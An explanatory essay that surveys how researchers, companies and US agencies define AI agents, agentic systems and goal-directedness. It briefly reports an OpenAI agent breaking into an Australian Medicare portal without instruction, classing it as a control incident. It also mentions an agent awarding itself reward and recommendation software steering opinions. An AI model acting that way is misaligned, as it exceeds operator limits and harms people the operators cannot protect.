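Mainstream AI researchers paid little attention to building agents until the mid to late 1980s. A few years later the subject was fashionable, and the consultancy Ovum predicted an industry worth $3.5 billion by 2000. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, surveyed the field, partly out of concern that "agent" might become a "noise" term. They began with a weak notion of agency that they expected to cause little argument. It requires a computer system to have four properties:

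- autonomy, which means that it operates without direct intervention by people or other systems, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability, which means that it communicates with other agents, and possibly people, in some kind of language;
- reactivity, which means that it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time;
- pro-activeness, which means that it takes the initiative in pursuing goals and doesn't only respond to events.

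They imagined a digital assistant that interrupts its user to show her an email saying a conference has accepted her paper. Without prompting, it then searches several databases for ways to get there and presents the cheapest and most convenient ones. The assistant shows reactivity when it notices the email and pro-activeness when it starts on the travel arrangements. The payroll program has neither, since it does nothing until someone runs it and then does the same thing every time. Pro-activeness is the hardest of the four to define, and researchers have since tried to measure it.

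Many AI researchers used what Wooldridge and Jennings called the stronger notion of an agent. Such an agent has the four properties, and its designers also describe or build it using concepts that normally apply to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Some researchers added emotions. Others discussed whether agents should be able to move between computers, never knowingly give false information, or always try to do what people ask.

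Yoav Shoham pointed out that we can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. He thought we learn nothing new from this description, and Dennett had made the same objection to treating a lectern as an agent. Wooldridge and Jennings agreed, but they thought talk of beliefs can be useful even when we know how a system works. Someone with a complete technical description of a computer still wouldn't use it to explain why a menu appears when she clicks on an icon. They concluded that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires Dennett's intentional stance. This definition excludes the light switch, but it makes agency depend partly on which descriptions people find simple.

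### Telling an agent from a program

Franklin and Graesser compared ten definitions of an agent and suspected that each had grown out of the examples its author had in mind. They admitted that their own definition had too. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time. The system pursues its own agenda, which a designer may have given it, and its actions affect what it senses later.

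The payroll program fails to qualify as an agent for two reasons. Printing this month's payslips doesn't normally change the hours the program will read next month, and it does nothing between runs. Programming it to start itself on the last Friday of every month might meet the continuity requirement, but its output would still not affect its later input.

Xbiff, a Unix program, is a harder case. It continually checked a user's mailbox and changed an icon on the screen when there was unread mail. Wooldridge counts it as an agent in *Intelligent Agents*, a 1999 textbook chapter, because it monitors its surroundings and acts on them. It also passes most of Franklin and Graesser's test, since it runs continuously and nobody has to feed it messages. But changing the icon affects the mailbox only if the user notices and opens her mail, and Franklin and Graesser held that an agent shouldn't need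 anyone else to interpret or use its output. On a strict reading of their test, xbiff is not an agent. A program that moved junk mail to another folder would be one, because it would find fewer messages the next time it checked.

Franklin and Graesser similarly held that a spell checker that checks a document when the writer asks is typically not an agent, but one that corrects words as the writer types might be. They also accepted that a thermostat counts as an agent, because switching on the heating changes the temperature it then measures. They intended to define only the broadest class of agents, which researchers could narrow by adding properties such as learning or mobility.

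### Sensors, effectors and rationality

The best-known definition in AI is broader still. In "Intelligent Agents", a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A person has eyes and hands, and a robot has cameras and motors. A thermostat also counts as an agent because it has a thermometer and a switch that controls the heating. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides adapted from the book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots.

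Franklin and Graesser objected that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent, including a payroll program. But Russell and Norvig meant the idea of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. They treated a clock as a "degenerate" agent that perceives nothing. In a later edition of their chapter *Intelligent Agents*, they accepted that a calculator could count too, but thought that viewing it as an agent would hardly help anyone understand it.

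AI researchers were more interested in what makes an agent rational than in how to define an agent. An ideal rational agent always takes the action that it can expect to score best on some performance measure, given everything it has perceived so far and any knowledge its designer built in. Rationality therefore doesn't require success. A man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend is rational even if a door falls off a passing airliner and kills him.

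Someone outside the agent chooses the performance measure, and that choice affects whether the agent counts as rational. The later edition describes a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It cleans the square it is on if that square is dirty, and otherwise moves to the other one. Suppose it scores one point per step for each clean square, and clean squares stay clean. The vacuum cleaner is then rational, because no other machine with the same sensors and movements could expect to do better. But if it also loses a point for each move, it is irrational, because once both squares are clean it keeps moving back and forth, scoring one point per step when it could score two by staying still. If the measure is instead the amount of dirt collected, a rational vacuum cleaner will dump the dirt out and collect it again.

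Russell and Norvig also used "autonomy" in an unusual sense. They called a system autonomous to the extent that its behaviour depends on its own experience rather than its designer's knowledge. A thermostat that runs for years untouched is quite autonomous in the ordinary sense but not in theirs, because it never departs from its built-in rule.

Bent, like Benthall and Clark (2025) in *Validity Is What You Need*, credits Russell and Norvig with a stricter definition, in which agents also persist over time, adapt to change and pursue goals. Those are reasonable expectations of a sophisticated agent, but a clock or a calculator could hardly meet them all.

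### Beliefs, desires and intentions as data

Some researchers built the human concepts into the program itself. They started from Bratman's view that an intention is a commitment, separate from beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, illustrate this approach with OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. In such a system, beliefs are stored information about the world, such as wind speeds. Desires are objectives, which may conflict, and intentions are the courses of action the system has chosen.

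Rao and Georgeff argued that a system needs stored intentions because the world changes while the system is working. If it reconsiders every decision whenever conditions change, it may still be calculating when they change again, but if it never reconsiders, it may follow a plan that can no longer work.

Suppose an aircraft is due to land at 19:00 and a report of a stronger headwind arrives. The program then goes through one cycle:

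1. It reads the report from a queue of new events and lists the available options, such as a higher speed or a shorter route.
2. It selects one or more options, in this case the higher speed, and adds them to its intentions.
3. If an intention calls for an action now, it takes that action. Here it advises the controllers to have the aircraft speed up.
4. It adds anything that has happened in the meantime, such as a new radar position, to the queue.
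5. It drops any desires and intentions that it has achieved or that have become impossible, and begins again.

The designer also decides how firmly the system keeps to its intentions. The part of OASIS that set the landing order kept to that order until every aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind alone did not make it recalculate. Rao and Georgeff called this "single-minded" commitment. A "blindly committed" agent would reject any new information that conflicted with its plan, while an "open-minded" one would also give up the plan if its desires changed.

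When developers of an air-combat simulation replaced their old rules for pilots' reasoning with plans written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI), the time needed to change tactics fell from two months to less than a day. According to the survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, the model has been the basis for much of the research on designing autonomous agents for 30 years. But this is evidence only that beliefs and intentions are a convenient way to organise a program. Rao and Georgeff accepted a variable or a database entry as a "belief".

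### Learning from rewards

The programmers of OASIS wrote its plans in advance. In reinforcement learning, the program has to find out for itself what works. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, then receives a number called a reward and observes the new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and it adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. The best policy takes later rewards into account, as in an equation that Benthall and Clark give:

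V(x) = max over a of { F(x, a) + β V(T(x, a)) }

V(x) is the value of state x. F(x, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a, and T(x, a) is the state that follows. The discount factor β, usually between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The value of a state is the highest total the agent can get from any action, where the total is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

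Suppose a robot vacuum earns 3 points for cleaning with a full battery, which leaves the battery low. It can then clean one more patch for 1 point and go flat, or return to its dock for no points and recharge. If the discount factor β is 0.5, a full battery is worth 4 points and a low one is worth 2. Docking is better, because half of 4 is more than the 1 point for the extra patch. If β is 0.2, docking is worth about 0.6, so the best policy is to clean the last patch and go flat.

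In reinforcement learning, only part of the vacuum counts as the agent. *Reinforcement Learning*, a set of notes on Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, defines the agent as the learner and decision-maker, and the environment as everything outside it. By convention, anything the agent can't change at will belongs to the environment. This includes the vacuum's battery, even though it is inside the casing, because the program can't recharge it just by deciding to. In their slides for the book, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto say that a whole animal or robot would contain many such agents.

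The reward calculation also belongs to the environment. As *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains, the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. If the vacuum could award itself points, it could earn them without cleaning. The agent may know exactly how the environment works and still fail at the task, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works but be unable to solve it. Researchers can also put the boundary in different places for different purposes. Barandiaran and colleagues would object, since they require an agent to draw its own boundary.

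### Learning, persistence and mental states

All these researchers describe something that turns input into output, apart from odd cases such as the clock. For software, they mostly expect people to supply the goal, whether as a design objective, a performance measure or a reward. They disagree about what else an agent needs:

| Definition | Must it learn? | Must it persist? | Must it have mental states? |
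|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt's actor | No | No | No |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | No | Implied | No |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, strong notion | No | Implied | Yes, at least as a description |
| Franklin and Graesser | No | Yes | No |
| Russell and Norvig, any agent | No | No | No |
| Russell and Norvig, rational agent | Yes, unless it already knows its environment | No | No |
| Belief-desire-intention system | No | Yes | Yes, as stored data |
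| Reinforcement-learning agent | Yes | Yes, over repeated steps | No |

Researchers disagreed about learning partly because they had different applications in mind. Wooldridge notes that learning is essential for some and undesirable for others. An airport might not want its landing system to change its behaviour after engineers have tested it, but a robot exploring an unfamiliar building would do badly if it couldn't learn.

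Persistence affects what counts as a single agent. Franklin and Graesser considered a group of scheduling programs that come together to arrange one meeting and then disperse. Each program may be an agent, but the group isn't one because it doesn't last.

A definition that requires mental states may exclude fewer systems than it seems to, since Dennett was willing to say that even a thermostat has beliefs and desires. A thermostat would be harder to credit with an intention in Rao and Georgeff's sense, because it never chooses between plans and has nothing to reconsider when the weather changes.

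## What does "agentic" mean now?

When software companies call a product "agentic", they usually mean that a language model uses tools to carry out a task for someone. They disagree about how much the model has to decide for itself. Some reserve "agent" for systems in which the model chooses the order of the steps, while others use the word even if a programmer fixed the order in advance. Many researchers now describe how agentic a system is instead of asking whether it is an agent.

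### Does a fixed sequence count?

Suppose a shop wants software to handle refunds. The software has to look up the purchase, check the refund policy, issue the refund if the policy allows it, email the customer and close the ticket. Google describes two ways to build this with its Agent Development Kit (ADK). In the model-driven version, a language model receives written instructions and a list of tools, and decides after each result what to do next. In the fixed version, ordinary code sets the order of the steps, though it may still call a model for a step such as writing the email. Google prefers the fixed version for a job like this, because a model running in a loop may skip a step or invent one, and every extra decision takes time and costs money.

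The customer may get the same refund and email either way. But only the model-driven version could issue a refund without checking the policy, so the difference matters to the shop, which can't tell from the word "agent" which version it is buying.

Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents* separates "workflows", in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from "agents", in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic calls both agentic systems, so the fixed refund program is an agentic system but not an agent. LangChain, which makes the widely used LangGraph framework, draws the same distinction in almost the same words.

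OpenAI has published several definitions of an agent. *A practical guide to building agents* requires the model to control the workflow, which rules out the fixed refund program along with "simple chatbots, single-turn LLMs, or sentiment classifiers". *Building agents*, a page for developers, requires less. It defines an agent as an AI system with instructions, guardrails and tools for acting on the user's behalf. This excludes a chatbot that answers questions but includes a system that is connected to other systems and acts on the user's input, so the fixed program appears to qualify. It would probably not qualify under *A business leader's guide to working with agents*, which requires an agent to "plan, decide, and act independently".

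Google Cloud's *What is an AI agent?* defines agents as software that uses AI to pursue goals and complete tasks for users, with reasoning, planning and memory. The same page also counts "workflow agents" among the agents that work in the background. ADK's *Template agent workflows* uses this name for components that run other agents in a set order "without consulting an AI model". So in Google's vocabulary, the part of the refund program that contains no model can be an agent. Newer versions of ADK have replaced these components with more flexible ones, which Google calls workflows.

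| Definition | Is the fixed refund program an agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No, but it is agentic | Code sets the order of the steps |
| LangChain | No | Code sets the order of the steps |
| OpenAI, practical guide | No | The model must control the workflow |
| OpenAI, developer page | Apparently yes | It uses tools to act for the user |
| ADK | Yes, as a "workflow agent" | No model has to choose the order |

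Even Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents is hard to apply. Anthropic classes one design as a workflow even though a central model decides most of the steps, splitting a job into parts nobody listed in advance and handing them to other models. Microsoft avoids the problem by describing a spectrum from "model decides everything" to "code decides everything".

In *Building effective agents*, a blog post about Anthropic's guide, Willison complains that most people who use the word "agents" assume everybody shares their definition. Anthropic and OpenAI don't treat the word as a mark of quality, at least when they write for programmers. Both advise using something simpler than an agent where it will do the job.

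### From a label to a matter of degree

If control can be divided between model and code in many ways, it makes sense to ask how agentic a system is. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, observe that researchers increasingly prefer "agentic" to "agent", partly because people had long used "agent" for chatbots and other software that only seemed to act. They also borrow the term "agenticness" from Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI to describe agency as a spectrum.

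Two groups worked out what such a spectrum might measure in 2023. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They listed four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
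- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it behaves as if its makers had built or trained it for a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach into the future.

Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write up the results. A more agentic system would need only the topic and would find and sort the papers itself, even if the user couldn't tell it which ones were relevant.

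Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to challenge the idea that developers fully control what their systems do. They knew critics would say that the word shifts blame onto machines, a concern some sociologists share. They replied that the law can hold an employer liable for careless hiring when an employee causes harm, so calling a system an agent need not excuse the people behind it.

Their list doesn't include weights, and they don't always treat agency as a matter of degree. They write that many factory robots "are autonomous but do not have agency", because the robots stay inside the factory and affect only the product. But a robot that welds car doors with no human in between has a very direct impact, so by their own list it should have at least a little agency.

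In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published the same year, Shavit and colleagues wrote that agentic systems keep taking actions that contribute to goals over a long period, "without their behavior having been specified in advance". They broke agenticness down into the complexity of the goals a system can achieve, the complexity of the environments it can achieve them in, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how reliably it works with little supervision. Agenticness therefore depends more on competence here than in Chan and colleagues' account. An unsupervised program that deletes the wrong files has a direct impact, which is one of Chan and colleagues' characteristics, but it isn't reliable.

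Wissuchek and Zschech base their account partly on Barandiaran and colleagues' work on bacteria. Their conditions for agenticness are interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity. They take normativity to mean that goals guide the system's behaviour, even if people supply the goals. A robot vacuum cleaner meets this version of the normativity condition, although it failed the original one.

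### Four scales

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions from computer science, including those of Russell and Norvig and of Franklin and Graesser. From these they identified four properties and gave each a scale from 0 to 5. None of the properties requires a system to have mental states like a person's.

**Autonomy** can be rated on a scale adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. A system at level 1 can do a single task automatically. At level 3, it does most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions. At level 4, it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at level 5 it needs no oversight.

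**Goal complexity** starts at level 1, where the system pursues a single goal fairly directly. A level 2 system needs a more complicated series of actions, and a level 3 system can break a goal into subgoals. At level 4 the system has to balance and order many subgoals, and at level 5 it can also generate its own goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating goal complexity from how much work a task would take a person, which is close to what METR measures.

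**Generality** ranges from a single task, such as one game, to everything a human mind can do. Level 2 covers a family of related tasks, and level 3 covers several different kinds of task.

**Efficacy** combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. In a "mediated" environment, the system affects the world only through people, for example by recommending a trade that a banker then makes.

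| Impact on the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel used the scales to rate four systems. The last two rows show the ratings that their descriptions of the levels suggest for a robot vacuum cleaner and a coding agent, which they did not rate.

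| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The vacuum gets a 4 for autonomy because it cleans without help unless it gets stuck. It gets a 3 for efficacy because its effect on the physical world is small. It has one goal, a clean floor, but has to map the room, look for dust and recharge along the way. The coding agent works alone for long stretches but stops when it needs a decision from the programmer. Its changes to a program can last for years, though they usually reach customers only after someone approves them. Fixing the empty-basket bug might rate only a 3 for goal complexity, but the strongest agents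 can also finish jobs that would take an expert a week. The agent gets a 2 for generality because programming, like driving, is a family of related tasks, although the model inside the agent could do much else.

A profile like this is more informative than a single score. If we add up the levels, the vacuum and ChatGPT-3.5 both get 10, although they have very little in common. The sum is also meaningless because the levels only rank systems. The step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4, and a step in autonomy may not be equivalent to a step in generality.

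The scales aren't fully independent, however. The vacuum has high autonomy if its job is to clean floors, because it does the whole job by itself. If its job is housework, it automates only one task, and its rating drops to level 1. The autonomy rating therefore depends on how broadly we define the job, which the generality scale is supposed to measure.

Efficacy has a different problem, which is that the vacuum and the coding agent both get a 3, even though an agent with access to a live website could do far more damage. The table has no column for software that changes other software without a person in between. OpenAI's agent fit none of the columns when it broke into the Australian Medicare portal, because the portal was neither a simulation nor a physical object and no person carried out the agent's decisions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the table as initial guidance and expect others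 to adjust it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also mention a more exact measure of impact called empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005. It measures how far a system's actions can influence what its sensors pick up later. On a scale from 0 to 1, they would call impact constrained below 0.33 and comprehensive from 0.67 upwards. But empowerment leaves out effects that the system can't sense, such as a vacuum waking a baby in the next room.

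Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want regulators to match safeguards to a system's profile. Occasional reviews might be enough at autonomy level 1, but a system at level 4 might need constant monitoring and a way to override it. They don't think developers should aim for level 5 without strict limits on what the system can do. They also keep a yes-or-no test at the bottom of their scales, because they think something that has no goal, or cannot affect its environment, is not an agent.

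### Levels of autonomy

Developers can change a system's profile without changing the model, for example by giving it new tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can also choose how much autonomy a system has. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action.

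Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely to mean any impetus to act, because they accept that software may not have intentions in the full sense. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody checking it. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for advice has more agency and less autonomy.

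"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" sets out five levels, each named after the user's role. To show that the model doesn't determine the level, it gives an example in which the same model, with the same tools and computer, is asked at each level to help someone understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the research, and calls on the agent for summaries or code |
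| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, keeps some tasks such as the data analysis, and can take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the plan and findings and can pause the agent, but cannot edit its work directly |
| 4 | Approver | Gives or refuses approval when the agent asks for it |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the agent work |

At level 1, the agent may suggest a search that nobody asked for, as long as it waits for the user to accept. An agent can therefore be proactive with very little autonomy.

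Most benchmarks measure how well an agent does without help, so Feng and colleagues want separate tests of how much human involvement it needs. They also propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body would state an agent's level of autonomy.

A certificate would describe an agent's design more accurately than how people use it. A programmer who approves every request without reading it is officially an approver, but she isn't even observing the agent. To know how autonomous the agent is in practice, we would also need to know how often users refuse its requests or correct it.

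### Official definitions

Governments have mostly defined AI agents for particular purposes. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to keep them secure. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers systems that can plan and take "autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments". These systems have at least one generative AI model and scaffolding that gives it tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The word "discretionary" probably excludes the fixed refund program, since its model has little to decide. NIST also limited the request to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and left out ordinary chatbots. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which encourages industry to develop common standards, uses the shorter phrase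 "agents capable of autonomous actions".

In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which calls the systems "SI agents". SI is short for "super intelligence", the US administration's current name for AI of every kind. These agents "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal". The definition no longer mentions planning, and it now says only that such a system "typically" contains a model with scaffolding.

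The three agencies also define a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. This definition is more practical than a test based on intent, because investigators don't have to decide whether the agent intended anything. The Medicare breach seems to fit, because nobody had asked for a break-in. The definition will be harder to apply when the operator gave a very broad instruction.

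Other official definitions are much broader. The 2022 international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI agent as an "automated entity that senses and responds to its environment" and acts to achieve its goals, which is close to Russell and Norvig's definition. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, doesn't define agents. It regulates AI systems, which it describes as operating with "varying levels of autonomy", so a company can't avoid the law by arguing that its product isn't an agent.

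The 1999 American law on electronic contracts defines an "electronic agent" as any program used to start an action or respond to a message "without review or action by an individual". The fixed refund program meets this definition, as would a program with no AI.

### "AI agents" and "agentic AI"

NIST treats "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as two names for the same systems, but some authors distinguish them. *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (2025), by Ranjan Sapkota and colleagues, defines an AI agent as a single system built for a particular kind of task, and agentic AI as several agents that divide up a larger goal and coordinate their work. By these definitions, the model-driven refund program is an AI agent. If the shop adds one agent to detect fraud, another to deal with suppliers and a third to coordinate them all, it has agentic AI.

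Oracle's *What are AI agents?* similarly describes agents as software "within agentic AI systems". The Singapore government's governance framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, describes systems that use AI agents to plan and carry out several steps towards an objective. But Anthropic's "agentic systems" include workflows that contain no agents. A company that says it uses agentic AI may therefore have a team of cooperating agents, a single agent or a fixed sequence of steps.

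Because "agentic" has so many meanings, sellers can easily apply the word to old software. Gartner, a technology advisory firm, calls this "agent washing". In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI really did, and that many of the others had renamed chatbots, assistants and office-automation tools. The exact number is weakly supported, because Gartner's announcement did not list the companies or explain how it had counted them.

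Any such count also depends on how "agent" is defined. Calling the fixed refund program an agent is wrong by LangChain's definition but correct by ADK's. To show that a seller had merely relabelled a product, we would have to compare the software before and after the seller began calling it an agent and find no important change.

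## How can one test whether a system pursues a goal?

Several recent lists of what makes a system agentic include goal-directedness but give no way to detect it. Psychologists can test whether a rat presses a lever for the sake of the pellets by spoiling the pellets and seeing whether the rat keeps pressing. AI researchers want a test that also works for software, so they have tried to define mathematically what it means for behaviour to serve a goal. Three of their tests start from Dennett's idea that a system has goals if assuming it does helps us predict its behaviour. Even so, they give different results for a thermostat, which is a borderline agent by one test, fails another and can get the highest possible score on the third.

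### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A device description gives a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "if the room is below 20 degrees, switch on the heating". An agent description gives a goal, such as "keep the room close to 20 degrees", and assumes that the system acts more or less rationally to achieve it. We can describe any system in both ways, so the test is which kind of description predicts its behaviour better.

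The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which tells us how far evidence should change our confidence in a hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues start by giving "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each. They then work out how probable the observed behaviour would be under each hypothesis, averaging over all the goals or rules they are considering:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent, and D is its probability if the system is a device.

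One experiment applied this test to a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device description assumes that the triangle follows a fixed rule and responds only to its last move and whatever is in front of it, which still allows more than 100 trillion rules. The agent description assumes that the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and can make some mistakes on the way.

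In one trial the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. That exact path had a probability of about 12 in a million if the triangle was an agent and 13 in a billion if it was a device. Both numbers are small because any exact series of moves is improbable, but the first is over 900 times the second. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 0.999.

| What the triangle did | Which hypothesis fits better? | How many times more probable is the path? |
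|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | Device | Over 200 million |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 |
| Moved at random | Device | About 12 |

The slow route to the blue balloon still counts as strong evidence of a goal because the balloon was hard to reach. The random path fits neither hypothesis well, but the test includes only those two, so one of them has to be rated more likely.

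The result also depends on which agents and devices the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. "Agent" was much more probable if agents could change their goals, but "device" was more probable if they had to keep the same goal throughout. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the probability as relative to the observer's background knowledge. They also point out that if the observer counts every possible computer program as a device, one of those programs computes what a rational agent would do and then does it, so the evidence can favour "agent" by only a limited margin. To address this, they propose giving less weight to programs that take longer to run.

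A falling rock counts as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path curves. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge", since its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. They think an agent description can fit a system that only reacts. For example, the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves can play Go well without looking ahead. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts much of its behavior.

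The experiment also shows a weakness of the test. The experimenter chose the triangle's moves, so the triangle had no goal. If someone had moved the magenta balloon and replayed the same moves, the triangle would still have gone to the square where the balloon used to be. The test measures how well a goal describes what a system did, so a recording of purposeful behaviour passes as easily as the original.

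### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make a similar objection in *Discovering Agents*, using the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe but would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. They therefore propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A company meets this definition because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

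They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse sets off left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and slides to the other side the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The best choice changes if an experimenter changes the ice or the cheese:

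| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it sets off left | Chance of cheese if it sets off right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 75% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| 25% | 90% | 70% | 30% |

The test then goes as follows:

1. The experimenter chooses the variables: which way the mouse sets off, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese.
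2. She puts the mouse on the grid many times, until its behaviour settles, and records its policy. It sets off to the right.
3. She moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse time to learn. If it now sets off to the left, its policy depends on where the cheese is.
4. She puts the cheese back and makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that wants the cheese will learn to set off left in order to slide right.
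5. She makes the cheese equally likely on both sides and changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, it cared where it ended up only as a means of getting cheese.
6. She arranges for the mouse to end up on a random side whatever it does, and moves the cheese once more. If the mouse still changes its policy, it must be responding to the cheese for some reason other than what its own movements achieve.

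The mouse needs a chance to learn about each change, since even a person can't adapt to one they don't know about. The heavily trained mice in Manusky and colleagues' experiment kept pressing the lever after doing so began to delay their drink, so their pressing would not count as an agent's decision if this test were applied strictly.

A thermostat also fails this test. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes an experimenter who connects a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder still. But Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Similarly, they say that a program trained with rewards is usually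 not an agent once its policy stops changing, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

Kenton and colleagues think this correctly identifies where the goal-directedness of simple systems comes from, though it may seem to credit the thermostat with its designers' goals. Dretske also excluded the thermostat, but he looked at whether a system had learned in the past, whereas they ask whether it would adapt now.

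The test can also reveal a goal that a system's designers did not intend. Suppose a company worries that its video recommendations push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. It rewards its software for clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions should not increase the reward. But if the company built the model from records of past clicks, the model reflects how people respond to recommendations. If people responded differently, the model would change, and so would the software's policy. By this test, the software may still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

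### Why the variables come first

The procedure finds decisions and goals only among the variables the experimenter chose. If she recorded where the mouse ended up but not whether it got the cheese, she would conclude that its goal was to reach a particular square. If she left out which way the mouse set off, its final position could look like the decision. Kenton and colleagues also warn that grouping variables too coarsely may affect whether the procedure finds an agent.

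The experimenter can't avoid this by recording everything, because she has to know how to measure and change each variable. Kenton and colleagues suggest, for example, choosing variables that an agent might influence or care about, but to do that she needs some idea of what the agent and its goal might be before she can test for them.

Even with the right variables, the procedure can miscount agents. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a person and a robot who wanted exactly the same outcome, it attributed all their decisions to one agent. Their proof that the procedure works excludes cases like this. The proof also assumes that agents always make the best choice available, which few real agents do.

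*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) identifies another arbitrary choice, which is whether to include "mechanisms" in the description of a situation. The procedure separates ordinary variables, such as where the cheese is today, from mechanisms, such as how often the cheese is on the right. The same situation can be described with or without mechanisms, but the procedure finds an agent only if they are included. MacDermott and colleagues also wanted to measure how goal-directed a system is, since Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes or no result.

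### Scoring a mouse

They called their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its behaviour better than chance by assuming that it is trying to bring that outcome about. A utility function U gives each outcome a number, and the score of a policy π is:

MEG_U(π) = max over π* in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

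D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The first logarithm measures how much probability a prediction π* gave to what the system did, and the second does the same for a random guess. The formula sums the difference between the two over all decisions, and E_π averages that sum over the system's actual behaviour. The maximum selects the prediction that does best.

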